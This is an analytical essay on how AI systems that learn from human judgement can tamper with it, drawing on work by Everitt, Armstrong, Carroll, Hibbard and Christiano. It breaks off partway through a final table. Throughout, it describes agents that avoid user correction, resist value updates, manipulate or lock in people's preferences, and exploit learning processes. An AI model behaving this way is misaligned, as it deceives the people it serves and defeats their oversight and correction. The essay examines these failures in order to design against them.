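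Current-reward-function optimisation resembles Hibbard's design, but it moves the reference time to the present at every step, whereas Hibbard's design keeps it at the end of the learning period until a scheduled update. If something changes the reward function, the agent will optimise the new one from then on, so the designers also have to decide how the agent should plan for such changes.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid of rocks and diamonds to show why this matters. The user wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the program's settings itself by stepping on certain squares.

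| Type of agent | What it does about the reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the settings to reward both | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function, and plans for how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user, to prevent the correction | Rocks |
| Uses the current function, and plans as if that function will govern all its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings | Diamonds |

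The agent that avoids the user protects its current standard, which would be good if the standard were right. The agent that gathers diamonds accepts correction, but it has no reason to protect its standard from accidents either. Everitt and colleagues' results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

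The results are about incentives, so they don't rule out influence as a side effect. An AI with nothing to gain from changing people's minds may still change them, just as a new road changes where people shop.

Something other than the AI could also alter evidence about the past. Hibbard reports Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's finding that an agent whose memory is stored in the outside world can't always tell whether something has modified that memory. He suggests keeping a small secure memory with cryptographic keys that could authenticate the rest. The AI would then have reason to protect the secure memory, which could become a problem if its owners wanted to open it.

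### Questions asked after launch

Even intact records from January would leave gaps. The resident may have said a lot about water but nothing about whether she would accept a dam. If the AI asks her in June, it gets her June opinion, which it has had five months to influence.

Suppose the AI first persuades her that unsafe water is fine, so that she says she never minded it, whatever she thought in January. A sound AI would learn nothing from this, because she would say it whether or not she had minded. Its estimate of the chance that she didn't mind in January would stay at 10 per cent. But if the designers had told it that such reports are right 98 per cent of the time, its estimate would rise to 84 per cent.

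That error is large enough to change what the AI does. Suppose the January resident would score Repair at 0.8 whether or not she minded unsafe water, and would score leaving the water unsafe at 0.1 if she minded and 1.0 if she didn't. If the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she doesn't mind, leaving the water unsafe has an expected score of 0.19. At 84 per cent, the expected score is 0.86, which is higher than Repair's. An AI that scores plans by what it will believe about her once they are finished would therefore persuade her before asking her. An AI that used only its present beliefs wouldn't plan this, but if it had influenced her by accident, it would still misread her answer and call off the repairs.

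The 98 per cent rule is what statisticians call a likelihood, a rule for how probable each piece of evidence is given the fact in question. Everitt and colleagues identify the likelihood as a weak point of any AI that tries to infer a person's true preferences. The AI never observes those preferences directly, so it can't learn the rule from its data, and the designers have to write it. One proposal is to assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. But this assumption doesn't fit evidence that the AI has tampered with, since a manipulated or coerced person may say things that have little to do with her wishes. The designers also have to choose the AI's initial beliefs, which strongly affect its conclusions.

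Writing a better rule would mean modelling how each kind of contact with the AI affects what people later say about their past. That is a hard problem in psychology, and the AI would probably come to understand it better than the people who wrote the rule.

A sound AI has no incentive to distort the evidence, but it does have an incentive to get more of it. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to find out what she prefers.

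### Learning that an agent can steer

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warned that an agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues later formalized this concern in two definitions. They treat a learning process as any rule that assigns probabilities to possible reward functions based on everything an agent has done and seen.

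- A process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Otherwise it is unriggable.
- A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the agent's environment, and the agent's actions merely help it find out those facts. Otherwise it is influenceable.

In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history), where the sum is over all possible worlds. The agent's actions affect the history it sees, but not which world it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

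Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent she asks tells her. Whether the process is riggable depends on what she knows:

- If she knows that her parents agree, but not on what, either parent's answer reveals a settled fact. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, her chances are even whichever one she asks. She can't rig the result, but she can influence it, because when her parents disagree her choice of parent decides her career.
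- If she knows that her mother will say banker and her father doctor, she can pick her career by picking whom to ask. The process is riggable.

Suppose that banking earns a reward of 10 by a banker's standard and medicine earns 1 by a doctor's. In the riggable case, the child asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career results. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet asking her father would have earned more by both the banker's standard (10 instead of 9) and the doctor's (1 instead of 0). She accepts a certain loss by both standards to be judged by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to this kind of sacrifice under some reassignment of its reward functions.

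They also trained simple agents on a grid version of the problem, in which each move reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent never asked. It remained officially undecided and went for the banker's money, which earned it 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct standard. An agent that went by what the mother would have said collected the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The grid is tiny, but the result shows that not asking can also be a way of steering.

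An unriggable process can still give an agent very bad incentives. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

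In these terms, the resident's opinion in January is a fact about the world, and an AI that infers it soundly has an uninfluenceable process. Taking her June answer at face value made the process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues offer a general fix in the last version of their envelope example. The agent must maximise the reward that the envelope *would have* contained in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

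Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar design, in which the agent works out how people would have set its reward function if it had followed a fixed and harmless policy. The agent can learn how people form and express their wishes, so the designers don't have to write the likelihood by hand. But the design works only if people's minds work the same way in the real world and the imagined one. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that people would not have made in the imagined world.

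An uninfluenceable learning process also doesn't protect people if the standard itself rewards changing them. A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces Armstrong and colleagues' paper, imagines an agent whose reward function is certain from the start and measures how much its teacher smiles. The agent can't influence which reward function it has, but it still has every reason to drug the teacher to make him smile. A judge from before the AI acted has the same weakness if she gives high scores to any future whose inhabitants say they are satisfied. Although the AI then has no reason to change her, it has a strong incentive to change the inhabitants so that they say this.

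These protections also make the AI harder to correct, because the judge can't revise a judgement that was fixed to keep it safe from the AI. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

### A judge whom AI has already influenced

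A reference time before launch protects the judge only from the system launched then, and an earlier system may already have influenced her. In Hibbard's design, people talk to the surrogate agents throughout the learning period, and the reference time comes at the end of it. He considers the surrogates safe because each communicates with just one person. That limits their power over society, but an agent can flatter someone by understanding only her, and Hibbard allows that the surrogates may have utility functions of their own. The models that Williams and Carroll trained on user feedback didn't need a model of society to find the users they could manipulate.

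If a surrogate had made the resident indifferent to her water by the reference time, the acting agent would faithfully serve the indifferent resident, even if its records were intact and its estimate of her was sound. The paperclip advertisement works the same way, except that the influence came from a human marketer.

Designers could try to avoid this by setting the reference time even earlier, before people had spent much time with persuasive machines. But the AI would then have less evidence about the judge, and most of it would have been collected by people who never expected it to be used this way. The judge would also be evaluating a world less like her own.

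## When the judge's values change

An AI that serves the judge's January opinions will still be serving them twenty years later, whatever she has learned since. How much this matters depends on why she would now answer differently. She may have been in a bad mood in January, or she may have come to care about other things.

### Different answers on the same day

People sometimes judge the same question differently when asked again, even a short time later. In *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* (1989), the economist Colin Camerer asked people to repeat one of their choices between gambles in the same session, and nearly a third reversed it. Other economists found reversal rates of about a quarter in similar experiments.

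The order of questions also affects people's answers. In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters. Just over a third of people said yes when this question came first, compared with nearly three quarters when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, found the effect again in an updated version with 36 groups of participants.

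Averaging deals well with random reversals. If everyone has a usual answer and gives it with the same probability each time, a reversal rate of 32 per cent means that people give their usual answer 80 per cent of the time. The majority of five separate answers would then match it 94 per cent of the time. The five answers have to be independent, so asking someone five times during the same bad mood would not work. Averaging over many people also cancels out individual moods.

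Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If the pollsters had always asked about American reporters first, a million extra respondents would only have made the inflated figure more precise. Using each order for half the people would have given about 55 per cent, which neither order produces and which may not be what people would say after thinking it over. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half a town loves a new dam and the other half hates it, the average is about the same as if nobody cared much.

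Carroll and colleagues think that hunger, mood and new information should generally not count as changes in what a person wants. Someone who turns down a second breakfast hasn't changed her mind about breakfast. But designers have to make decisions about values to separate these from a real change of mind. For example, designers who model beliefs separately from preferences would probably want the AI to score outcomes as the person would if her beliefs were correct, because otherwise the AI could gain by deceiving her.

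A person's judgements at 10 and at 90 would probably differ even after a perfect correction for mood and misinformation. Averaging the two would give a judgement that the person held at neither age.

### Lock-in

When Bob's initial preferences scored every step, he was safe from an AI that could turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because he started out in his natural state. Carroll and colleagues also consider the case where he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts work. His initial self now gives exposure to conspiracy theories 100 per step and being left alone −100. Over ten steps, exposing him every time scores 1,000 and leaving him alone scores −1,000.

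Bob would have returned to his natural state if the AI had done nothing, but the AI keeps exposing him. If he recovers by chance, the AI turns him back into a conspiracy theorist, although he now hates the idea. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who discuss the danger that advanced AI could lock in the values of whole societies.

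Asking Bob again every year wouldn't necessarily free him. By the next survey, the AI would have given him another year of conspiracy theories, and he would ask for more.

Lock-in can also work through small acts of obstruction. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together. The player wants a high score, but of the two jobs available, she likes only delivering finished dishes. Each onion she puts in a pot moves her halfway towards preferring onions. One day, while crossing the kitchen, she notices that she could drop an onion in a pot on her way back, which would take almost no effort and would raise the score. A robot that serves her initial taste has reason to block her way, because after one onion she would start to play differently.

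### How serving old values can change a person

An AI that serves someone's initial values may still change the person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would hate it.

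Derek's initial self gives high scores to a life of poetry, so an AI that serves that initial self pushes him into it. The later Derek, who has to live as a poet, scores each step at −10. After a hundred steps his total is −1,000, and the AI is still encouraging him. Even lower scores wouldn't change the AI's choice, because its objective doesn't include the later Derek's scores.

Real-time reward scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. Optimizing it ruins Bob, but the AI leaves Derek alone. Final reward scores everything by the person's preferences at the end, and it gives Derek the worst outcome of all. The AI keeps him a poet until the last step and then stops, so he becomes ambitious again and, at the end, approves of all the poetry.

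Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples is less realistic but shows the mechanism more clearly. A man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one and scores his situation at −1. The AI can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration. He then drinks two units, which his initial self scores at 0, a perfect result. His anxious self scores the same situation at −5, losing one point for missing his target, as before, and four more for worry.

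In both examples, the man's earlier verdict is fixed, but the AI can reach the outcome he wanted only by changing who he is. An AI that follows a person's earlier judgement can therefore still change people to achieve what that person asked for.

### Which self should decide?

Derek's case is hard because philosophers disagree about which of his selves has authority over his life. Parfit discusses the question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that when he was young he wanted most of all to be a poet, and that this desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it. He then asks whether he has a reason to write poems now that he no longer wants to be a poet.

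Most people would say that a desire stops mattering once we lose it, but it is hard to explain why. Most of us think we should save for a retirement whose pleasures we don't yet want, so a desire can apparently matter at a time when we don't have it. If future desires count, it seems arbitrary to ignore past ones. The usual reply is that many desires rest on judgements about what is worthwhile. When a man stops believing that poetry is the best way to live, his old desire matters no more than an old belief he now thinks false. This reply doesn't cover people who lost their old values through exhaustion or an advertisement, since they never found fault with those values.

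Parfit illustrates the earlier self's claim with a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise not to consent even if he asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, she may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. An AI that serves an earlier judge is in much the same position as the wife. The argument is persuasive partly because the young man's ideals are attractive. If he had been a reactionary who feared becoming kinder, most readers would want her to break the promise.

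L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different problem for the earlier self. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. You can't know what it is like to be a vampire without becoming one, and becoming one would change what you care about. Paul argues that you therefore can't choose in the ordinary way, by imagining each life and comparing them. She thinks having a first child is often such a choice. If she is right, a judge deciding in advance may be unable to assess some of the futures that matter most, however honestly the AI describes them.

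Critics reply that people can learn from others who have already made the change, or assign probabilities to how much they would like it. Paul answers that someone who lets statistics overrule her own perspective has given up an important part of running her own life. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become. None of this gives the later self's judgement automatic authority. Every vampire may recommend being a vampire, but becoming one may have caused that approval.

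Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person making a decision rather like a group, and combines the values of her past, present and future selves in a weighted average. Giving all the weight to one moment would be as odd as letting one member of a family decide everything. The usual objection, which also applies to adding up Bob's scores, is that points from different selves may not be comparable. The weights also matter a great deal when an AI can choose which future selves will exist. With Bob's numbers, an AI that exposes him at every step gets −100 per step from natural Bob and 100 from the later Bob. If it leaves him alone, only natural Bob exists, and he gives it 10 per step. Exposure scores higher once the later Bob has more than 55 per cent of the weight. It would therefore score higher if Bob at each of ten steps had equal weight, because nine of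 the ten would be conspiracy theorists.

Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive answer, but they remain cautiously optimistic. People help friends through changes of heart without a theory of whether the friend's earlier or later values should count, and the help is usually acceptable.

### Values as they would have developed without the AI

One way to avoid lock-in without rewarding manipulation is to let the judge's values move on, but only as they would have moved if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural-shift reward. It is the sum, over every step t and every cognitive state θ, of

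**P(θ_t = θ | the AI does nothing) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)**

Each version of the person scores a step, and her score counts in proportion to how likely she would have been to exist at that time without the AI. So the score of a version that only the AI could create doesn't count.

This helps Bob even if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, because without the AI he would have recovered after one step. His influenced self judges the first step and his natural self judges the rest. Over ten steps, the AI's best plan is to expose him once and then leave him alone, which scores 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. Exposing him at every step scores −800.

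The result depends on the point from which the AI imagines what would have happened without it. If it starts again at every step from Bob as he is then, the Bob it has already influenced always judges its next action. The AI exposes him to conspiracy theories, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and the AI exposes him again. The AI will let Bob recover only if the imagined history starts at launch and is never restarted.

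The natural-shift reward does not solve Derek's case. Without the AI he would have kept dreaming of poetry, so his ambitious self judges every step and the AI still makes him a poet. To prevent this, Carroll and colleagues consider allowing only plans that leave the person's development as it would have been without the AI. In most of their examples, that means the AI does nothing. Neither approach allows the AI to help people's values develop better than they would have on their own, even though good teachers do this.

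It can also be hard to define what doing nothing means for a system that people use all day. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues take ordinary news as the default because a site ranked by readers' votes would probably show it, though they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A person's development without the AI may also involve manipulation, since she would still have watched the paperclip advertisement.

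### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that doesn't require anyone to decide which changes are legitimate. A plan is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction:

**EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ**

EU_θ is the expected total score that the person in state θ would give. The AI picks a passing plan that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. The rule allows the AI to influence people, as long as no version of them objects. It protects both Bob and Derek, because natural Bob objects to the conspiracy theories and the unhappy poet objects to the poetry.

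The drawback is that the AI often does nothing. The personal trainer is not allowed to nudge Diana off the sofa, because Diana objects when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if no useful plan passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

But the rule can also block plans that nobody has any reason to oppose yet. Suppose the AI could persuade the resident of the town with unsafe water that her water is fine. Once persuaded, she would see no point in digging up the streets, so she would prefer inaction to Repair. The rule gives her persuaded self a veto because the AI could persuade her, even if it never persuades anyone. A more persuasive AI could produce more such judges, and each can only remove plans from the list.

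The rule can also be too permissive. It allows the AI to frighten the man who drinks too little water, a result that Carroll and colleagues describe as hard to assess. His initial self prefers two units to one. His anxious self does too, because he would worry just as much if he drank one. Each self compares only the outcomes, so the rule doesn't account for whether it is better to be calm or anxious. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the rule could be extended so that people also score the change from one self to another.

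### An AI that resists updating

Hibbard would let the values that the AI serves change as people's values actually change. He thinks an AI that kept serving outdated values would be a catastrophe, and asks whether anyone today would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world. His acting agent therefore has to relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every time step, and redefine its utility function to match.

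Hibbard proves that an ideal agent wouldn't choose to make this update by itself, so he makes the update part of the agent's definition. It then happens whether or not the agent's current values favour it. But an agent that can foresee the update may try to prevent it, like the one that avoided its user so it could keep gathering rocks.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates the problem using an agent that can either bake one cake or kill three people. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it should value cakes and a 50% chance that it should value deaths. It can ask its programmers which is right, and it will believe their answer.

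In the simplest version, the agent judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 by those values. If it hears "death", it will kill three people, which is worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will kill the three people, which is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

Telling the agent to judge its future actions by its future values isn't enough. Suppose it has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1 by its new values, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent stays undecided, like the agent that never asked its parents about its career. If cakes were the easy option, it would be eager to ask.

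An agent like this wouldn't have to lie to anyone. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use ambiguous words. People often approve of pulling a lever to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several, but disapprove of pushing someone in front of the train to save the others. An agent that was supposed to generalise from simple examples could pick whichever one would get the answer it wanted. It could therefore exploit people's inconsistency from hour to hour, and averaging their answers won't help if the agent chooses when to ask.

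Armstrong calls his remedy conservation of expected ethics. Like the later requirement that learning be unriggable, it forbids the agent to shift the average standard it expects to end up with, so an agent that knows it will hear "cake" must value cakes already. But this rule isn't enough. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are easy, and expects to hear that the harder one is right. Asking which is right leaves the chances of cake and death even, so it satisfies the rule, but lowers the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1. So the rule has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

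He does give a recipe for an agent that doesn't mind being updated. It starts with utility function u and will switch to v when it receives a signal, which has a tiny chance of failing. When the switch happens, its utility becomes

**v − E(v, if the switch happens) + E(u, if the switch fails)**

plus a constant left over from earlier updates. E stands for the expected value. Suppose the agent expects to score 40 by its old standard if the switch fails and 15 by its new standard if it succeeds. On switching, it loses 15 and gains 40 in compensation, so it expects 40 either way. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u until the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging it. It also has no reason to steer the update towards a standard that is easier to satisfy.

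Because of this indifference, before an update the agent would sacrifice anything that matters only under its future standard for a tiny gain under its present one. If it were going to learn from an update in June that the resident had come to love a certain wood, it would cut the wood down in May to save her a few pence. It also has no reason to maintain the machinery that delivers updates, and it might build other agents without that machinery.

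### Hibbard's three conditions

Hibbard wants an agent that expects its values to change as people's do, so that updating them doesn't conflict with its goal. His self-modelling agent learns from experience how valuable its past actions turned out to be, scoring each action by the values people held just before it. Since those values are updated at every step, the agent learns the updating procedure instead of one fixed standard. But it could also learn that changing people leads to better scores later.

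To prevent this, the agent checks each past action for signs that it made people easier to please. It takes the stretch of history that followed the action and compares two ratings of it, one by people as they were just before the action and one by people as they were at a later time n. The difference is δ(n). Both ratings cover the same events, so a positive δ means that people's standards have changed in the agent's favour. Hibbard offers three conditions, and the designers must choose one:

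- **Condition 1:** δ(n) is never above zero.
- **Condition 2:** the sum of all the δ(n) is not above zero.
- **Condition 3:** the sum is not above zero when later differences count for more (the first once, the next twice, and so on).

An action that fails the chosen condition gets a value of 0, however much good it did. The table shows how the conditions apply to three invented cases.

| How people's ratings change after the action | δ at three later times | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
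|---|---|---|---|---|
| They become slightly harder to please | −0.1, −0.1, 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Brief enthusiasm, then regret | 0.2, −0.1, −0.2 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Early dislike, then growing approval | −0.3, 0, 0.2 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The last row could describe a town that slowly gives in to propaganda, or one that slowly learns to appreciate its new music school. The conditions don't distinguish between these cases, so a strict condition would discourage the agent from teaching people to enjoy anything. They also miss changes that don't raise the ratings. An AI could make people more obedient or less curious and still satisfy all three conditions, provided people were no easier to please afterwards. δ measures how far people's values have changed since the action, whatever caused the change. If a fashion made everyone more cheerful, the agent could lose credit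 for good work unrelated to the fashion.

Updating the list of judges can also cause a problem. If the agent left out people it predicted would die, it could gain from the death of anyone who was hard to please. For example, if three residents give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the death of the third would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.85. Hibbard therefore counts a dead person's score as 0, so the death would lower the average to about 0.57.

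Hibbard has no proof that his agent would keep to its designers' intention as the agent and humanity changed. His theorem about ideal agents doesn't apply to a real agent, because a real agent can only approximate his equations and other things in the world could modify it. He recommends estimating the probability that the agent will depart from the intention and finding ways to minimize that probability.

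## Letting each judge choose the next

Hibbard's agent replaces its old standard at every update and only then checks whether people have become easier to please. Christiano and colleagues would instead let each judge choose her successor in advance. Today's judge names someone in the near future whom she trusts, that person names someone slightly later, and the last person in the chain assesses whole futures.

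The judges form a chain because nobody today is qualified to score a world a century away. It might contain an alien form of life, and deciding whether that life matters morally could take concepts that people don't have yet. Even a completely honest AI couldn't explain the relevant facts to someone who lacked those concepts. But that person could still tell that she would rather leave a hard question to herself after a good night's sleep than to herself after a night in a police cell.

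### How the chain works

The proposal assumes that designers can get an AI to answer plain questions honestly about the futures it predicts, which is a hard problem in itself. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The AI considers many actions, each leading to a possible world. Most of these worlds contain people who could judge next, such as today's judge as she would be tomorrow.
2. Today's judge asks what would happen to each candidate over the next 24 hours and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most.
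3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick from the same set of worlds, then whom the next person would pick, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI predicts how much the last person would like the result of each action it could take now, and chooses an action on that basis.

In symbols, with J_n for the nth judge after today's:

- **J_0 = the judge as she is now**
- **J_n+1 = the person whom J_n would most trust to judge next**
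- **U(outcome) = the verdict of the last J on that outcome**

The choice in step 2 can rest on very ordinary considerations. Suppose one candidate is the judge as she would be tomorrow if the AI locked her door tonight, and another is the judge as she would be tomorrow if it didn't. If the first has eaten and the second has missed a meal, today's judge would lean towards the first. She doesn't try to work out what either would do with the job in fifty years.

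A judge will usually choose a near-future version of herself, because she trusts people who are much like her. But she can name someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely, and she can even name a machine. A firm or a neighbourhood could also serve as the judge instead of a single person. The people in the chain live more or less normal lives, unlike the idealised thinker in a definition Christiano published in 2012.

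Christiano and colleagues call this a rough proposal, and a realistic version would be more complicated. The AI can't know exactly who will exist tomorrow, so each judge chooses between probability distributions over people. A later judge may also have no food for the night and wish the AI had acted differently the week before. The AI should consider that complaint before it acts, which requires predicting what she would say under many combinations of present and future actions.

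The AI would not need to predict the last judge's opinions in detail, because whatever she wants, she will be unhappy if she has no power to get it. The AI can therefore keep people safe, gather resources useful for many purposes, and wait for people to make up their minds. Christiano and colleagues add that a hostile AI would face a similar problem if it gathered resources for later copies of itself, which would do the same for still later copies. They hope a helpful AI of equal intelligence could do this kind of reasoning too.

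This approach depends on people being fairly easy to keep safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complicated plans for them. People also have to accept an AI that mostly does the basics, as present-day morality understands them, until they know what else they want. The approach helps much less with decisions that can't wait. If a government had to decide this year whether to create a new kind of mind, it would have to rely on the judges it already had.

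### Where the judgement stays decoupled

The last judge scores worlds that she doesn't live in, so that the judgement stays decoupled. She asks the present AI what it predicts would happen in those worlds, much as today's judge would ask about a proposed plan.

In the town with unsafe water, the residents whom the AI has persuaded to accept the water would give their world 1.0. But the score comes from the last judge, who might have grown up with the repaired pipes and would give the persuaded town 0.1. To change that, the AI would need a last judge who didn't mind unsafe water, and she could become the last judge only if the earlier judges' choices led to her. Today's resident has no reason to choose a woman whom the AI has spent a month winning over.

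However, she can refuse only what she can recognise. She would not notice if a virus slowly changed her values while leaving her healthy for years, or if a sufficiently clever manipulator influenced her in conversation. For these cases, Christiano and colleagues rely on comparing many possible futures, as they do with the paperclip advertisement.

Scoring other people's worlds also has a drawback, which is that the last judge may want different things than everyone in the world she is scoring. If she has always lived in a city, she might give a low score to a life in the mountains that the people there have good reason to love.

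### Judging 2030 from 2029

Someone in 2026 who watched a film of people's lives in 2030 might be unable to tell whether things were going well for them. She could ask them, but she couldn't trust their answer if the AI had manipulated them.

With yearly handovers, she doesn't have to do either. She only has to decide whether people in 2027, a year still familiar to her, will be in a fit state to judge. If they are, they answer the same question about 2028. The 2028 judge then approves the 2029 judge, who decides whether 2030 looks good. The 2029 judge's approval is credible because the 2028 judge checked beforehand that she would be living in decent conditions.

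The checks concern things people already know how to assess, such as whether someone is eating normal food, breathing normal air and spending time with the people she usually sees. If she is, that is reason to think her mind is working roughly as it did the year before and that she can be left to form her own opinions, though it doesn't show that her political opinions are right.

The final step is harder than the earlier ones because the last judge has to assess whole futures, including some that may be nothing like her own. She should be wiser than anyone alive today and should have learned whatever today's AI systems know, but she may be no more familiar with those futures than people are now.

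### How hindsight gets back in

Jonathan Uesato, who led the earlier work on decoupled approval, points out in *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) that a scheme can appear to use foresight while relying on hindsight. Suppose the 2029 judge sees a predicted 2030 full of unfamiliar technologies, beliefs and customs. She can't tell whether it is good, but its people smile a lot and say they are happy. If she approves it for that reason, she has passed the decision to the people of 2030, whom the AI will have had a year to influence.

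How much harm this does depends on how well she understands the world in front of her. In the water example, her own scores were 0.8 for Repair and 0.1 for Persuade, while the residents' were 0.8 and 1.0. If she takes a weighted average of her scores and theirs, Repair gets 0.8 whatever the weights, and Persuade beats it only if the residents' scores have more than 78 per cent of the weight. She can give their scores a lot of weight without making a mistake, because she can see for herself that the water is unsafe.

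Suppose the town is so strange to her that she can't tell which plan is better and gives each 0.5. If the residents' score has even 1 per cent of the weight, Persuade wins by 0.002. A judge with no opinion of her own therefore lets the residents decide.

The same thing can happen through the evidence. A judge who watches a film of a street can form her own view of it, whereas a report by someone who lives there already contains that person's view. Uesato imagines an extreme case in which the AI predicts only the evaluation that someone living in the future would write. The present judge would then have only the later person's verdict to go on. The same would be true if the AI instead predicted camera footage of that person writing her evaluation.

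An honest AI wouldn't prevent this, because the report may be perfectly genuine. The resident wrote it herself and meant every word.

Uesato concludes that people need to get better at judging unfamiliar futures even with chained delegation, because people in one future who judge another may find it just as strange. Defenders of the chain reply that each handover should be about as hard as deciding what to do tomorrow. People's reasoning doesn't have to improve as fast as the AI does, because the AI protects them while they take their time.

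Both could be right, but about different worlds. If people can set their own pace, the 2029 judge will recognise most of what she sees in 2030. If they have to accept rapid changes to keep up with rivals, 2030 may baffle her even though it is only a year away, and she will be tempted to ask the people living then how they like it.

### Listing the influences people want

Even a judge who understands next year's world may not be able to tell whether someone has manipulated the people in it. One answer is to have people list the influences they want, instead of trying to detect manipulation. The AI would try to shield their thinking from everything else. The resident might list her family, her doctor, the town library and a weekly debate with her neighbours. The AI would try to block a brilliantly designed advertisement because it isn't on her list, so nobody would have to work out how it would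 have affected her.

Office networks often work this way, running only programs someone has approved. But the list also keeps out good things nobody thought of. If the resident had drawn up her list before she met her best friend, the friend would not be on it. She can add people later, but by then she may have heard of them only through somebody already on the list.

A related and more serious objection is that people improve their views largely by talking to each other, but they also use conversation to win votes, customers and admirers. Suppose the resident's brother is on her list. He wants her to support the dam, so he asks his own AI how best to persuade her. She still hears her brother talking about something he cares about, and his arguments may be excellent. If she takes him off the list, she loses the arguments along with the manipulation. A ban on persuasive messages would also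 block useful information, such as the facts about donations that the AI gave people in the experiment with professional canvassers.

People could agree not to use AI to persuade each other, or form small communities whose members trust one another to keep such an agreement. But someone would have to define what the agreement forbids, which brings back the problem the list was supposed to avoid. Communities that trusted only their own members would also find it hard to learn from anyone else.

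The list may still be worth having. It would stop a stranger's AI from approaching the resident directly, and most people would find it easier to name a few good influences than to recognise every bad one. It would do much less to stop bad influences that reach her through people she loves.

### How errors add up

Any judge may choose an unfit successor. Suppose there is one handover a year, each has an independent 1 per cent chance of going to someone unfit to judge, and a chain never recovers from a bad handover. The probability that every handover has been good is then 0.99^50, or about 0.61, after 50 years, and about 0.37 after 100 years.

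Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar calculation for AI systems that build their own successors. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he found that an alignment method that is 99.9 per cent accurate drops to roughly 95 per cent after 50 generations and around 60 per cent after 500.

Clark's 500 generations and the 50 handovers give nearly the same answer because the number of steps multiplied by the error rate is 0.5 in both. When errors are rare, the chain's chance of lasting depends almost entirely on that product. This matters for Christiano and colleagues' version, in which the first judge looks only 24 hours ahead. If every handover covered one day and had a 1 per cent chance of error, the chain would have less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year. To match the 61 per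 cent chance over 50 years, the daily error rate would have to be about 1 in 36,500.

Shorter steps should make each choice easier, but they help only if the error rate falls faster than the step length. If halving the step to six months cut the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent, the chain's chance of staying sound for 50 years would rise to 78 per cent. If the rate dropped only to 0.8 per cent, the chance would fall to 45 per cent.

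The errors may also share a cause. Suppose the only danger is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw in how the AI describes candidates, which would spoil every handover. Each handover still has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, but the whole chain now has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, because if the first handover is good, the rest are too.

| What can go wrong, and whether anyone can put it right | Chance of a sound judge after 50 handovers | After 500 handovers |
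|---|---|---|
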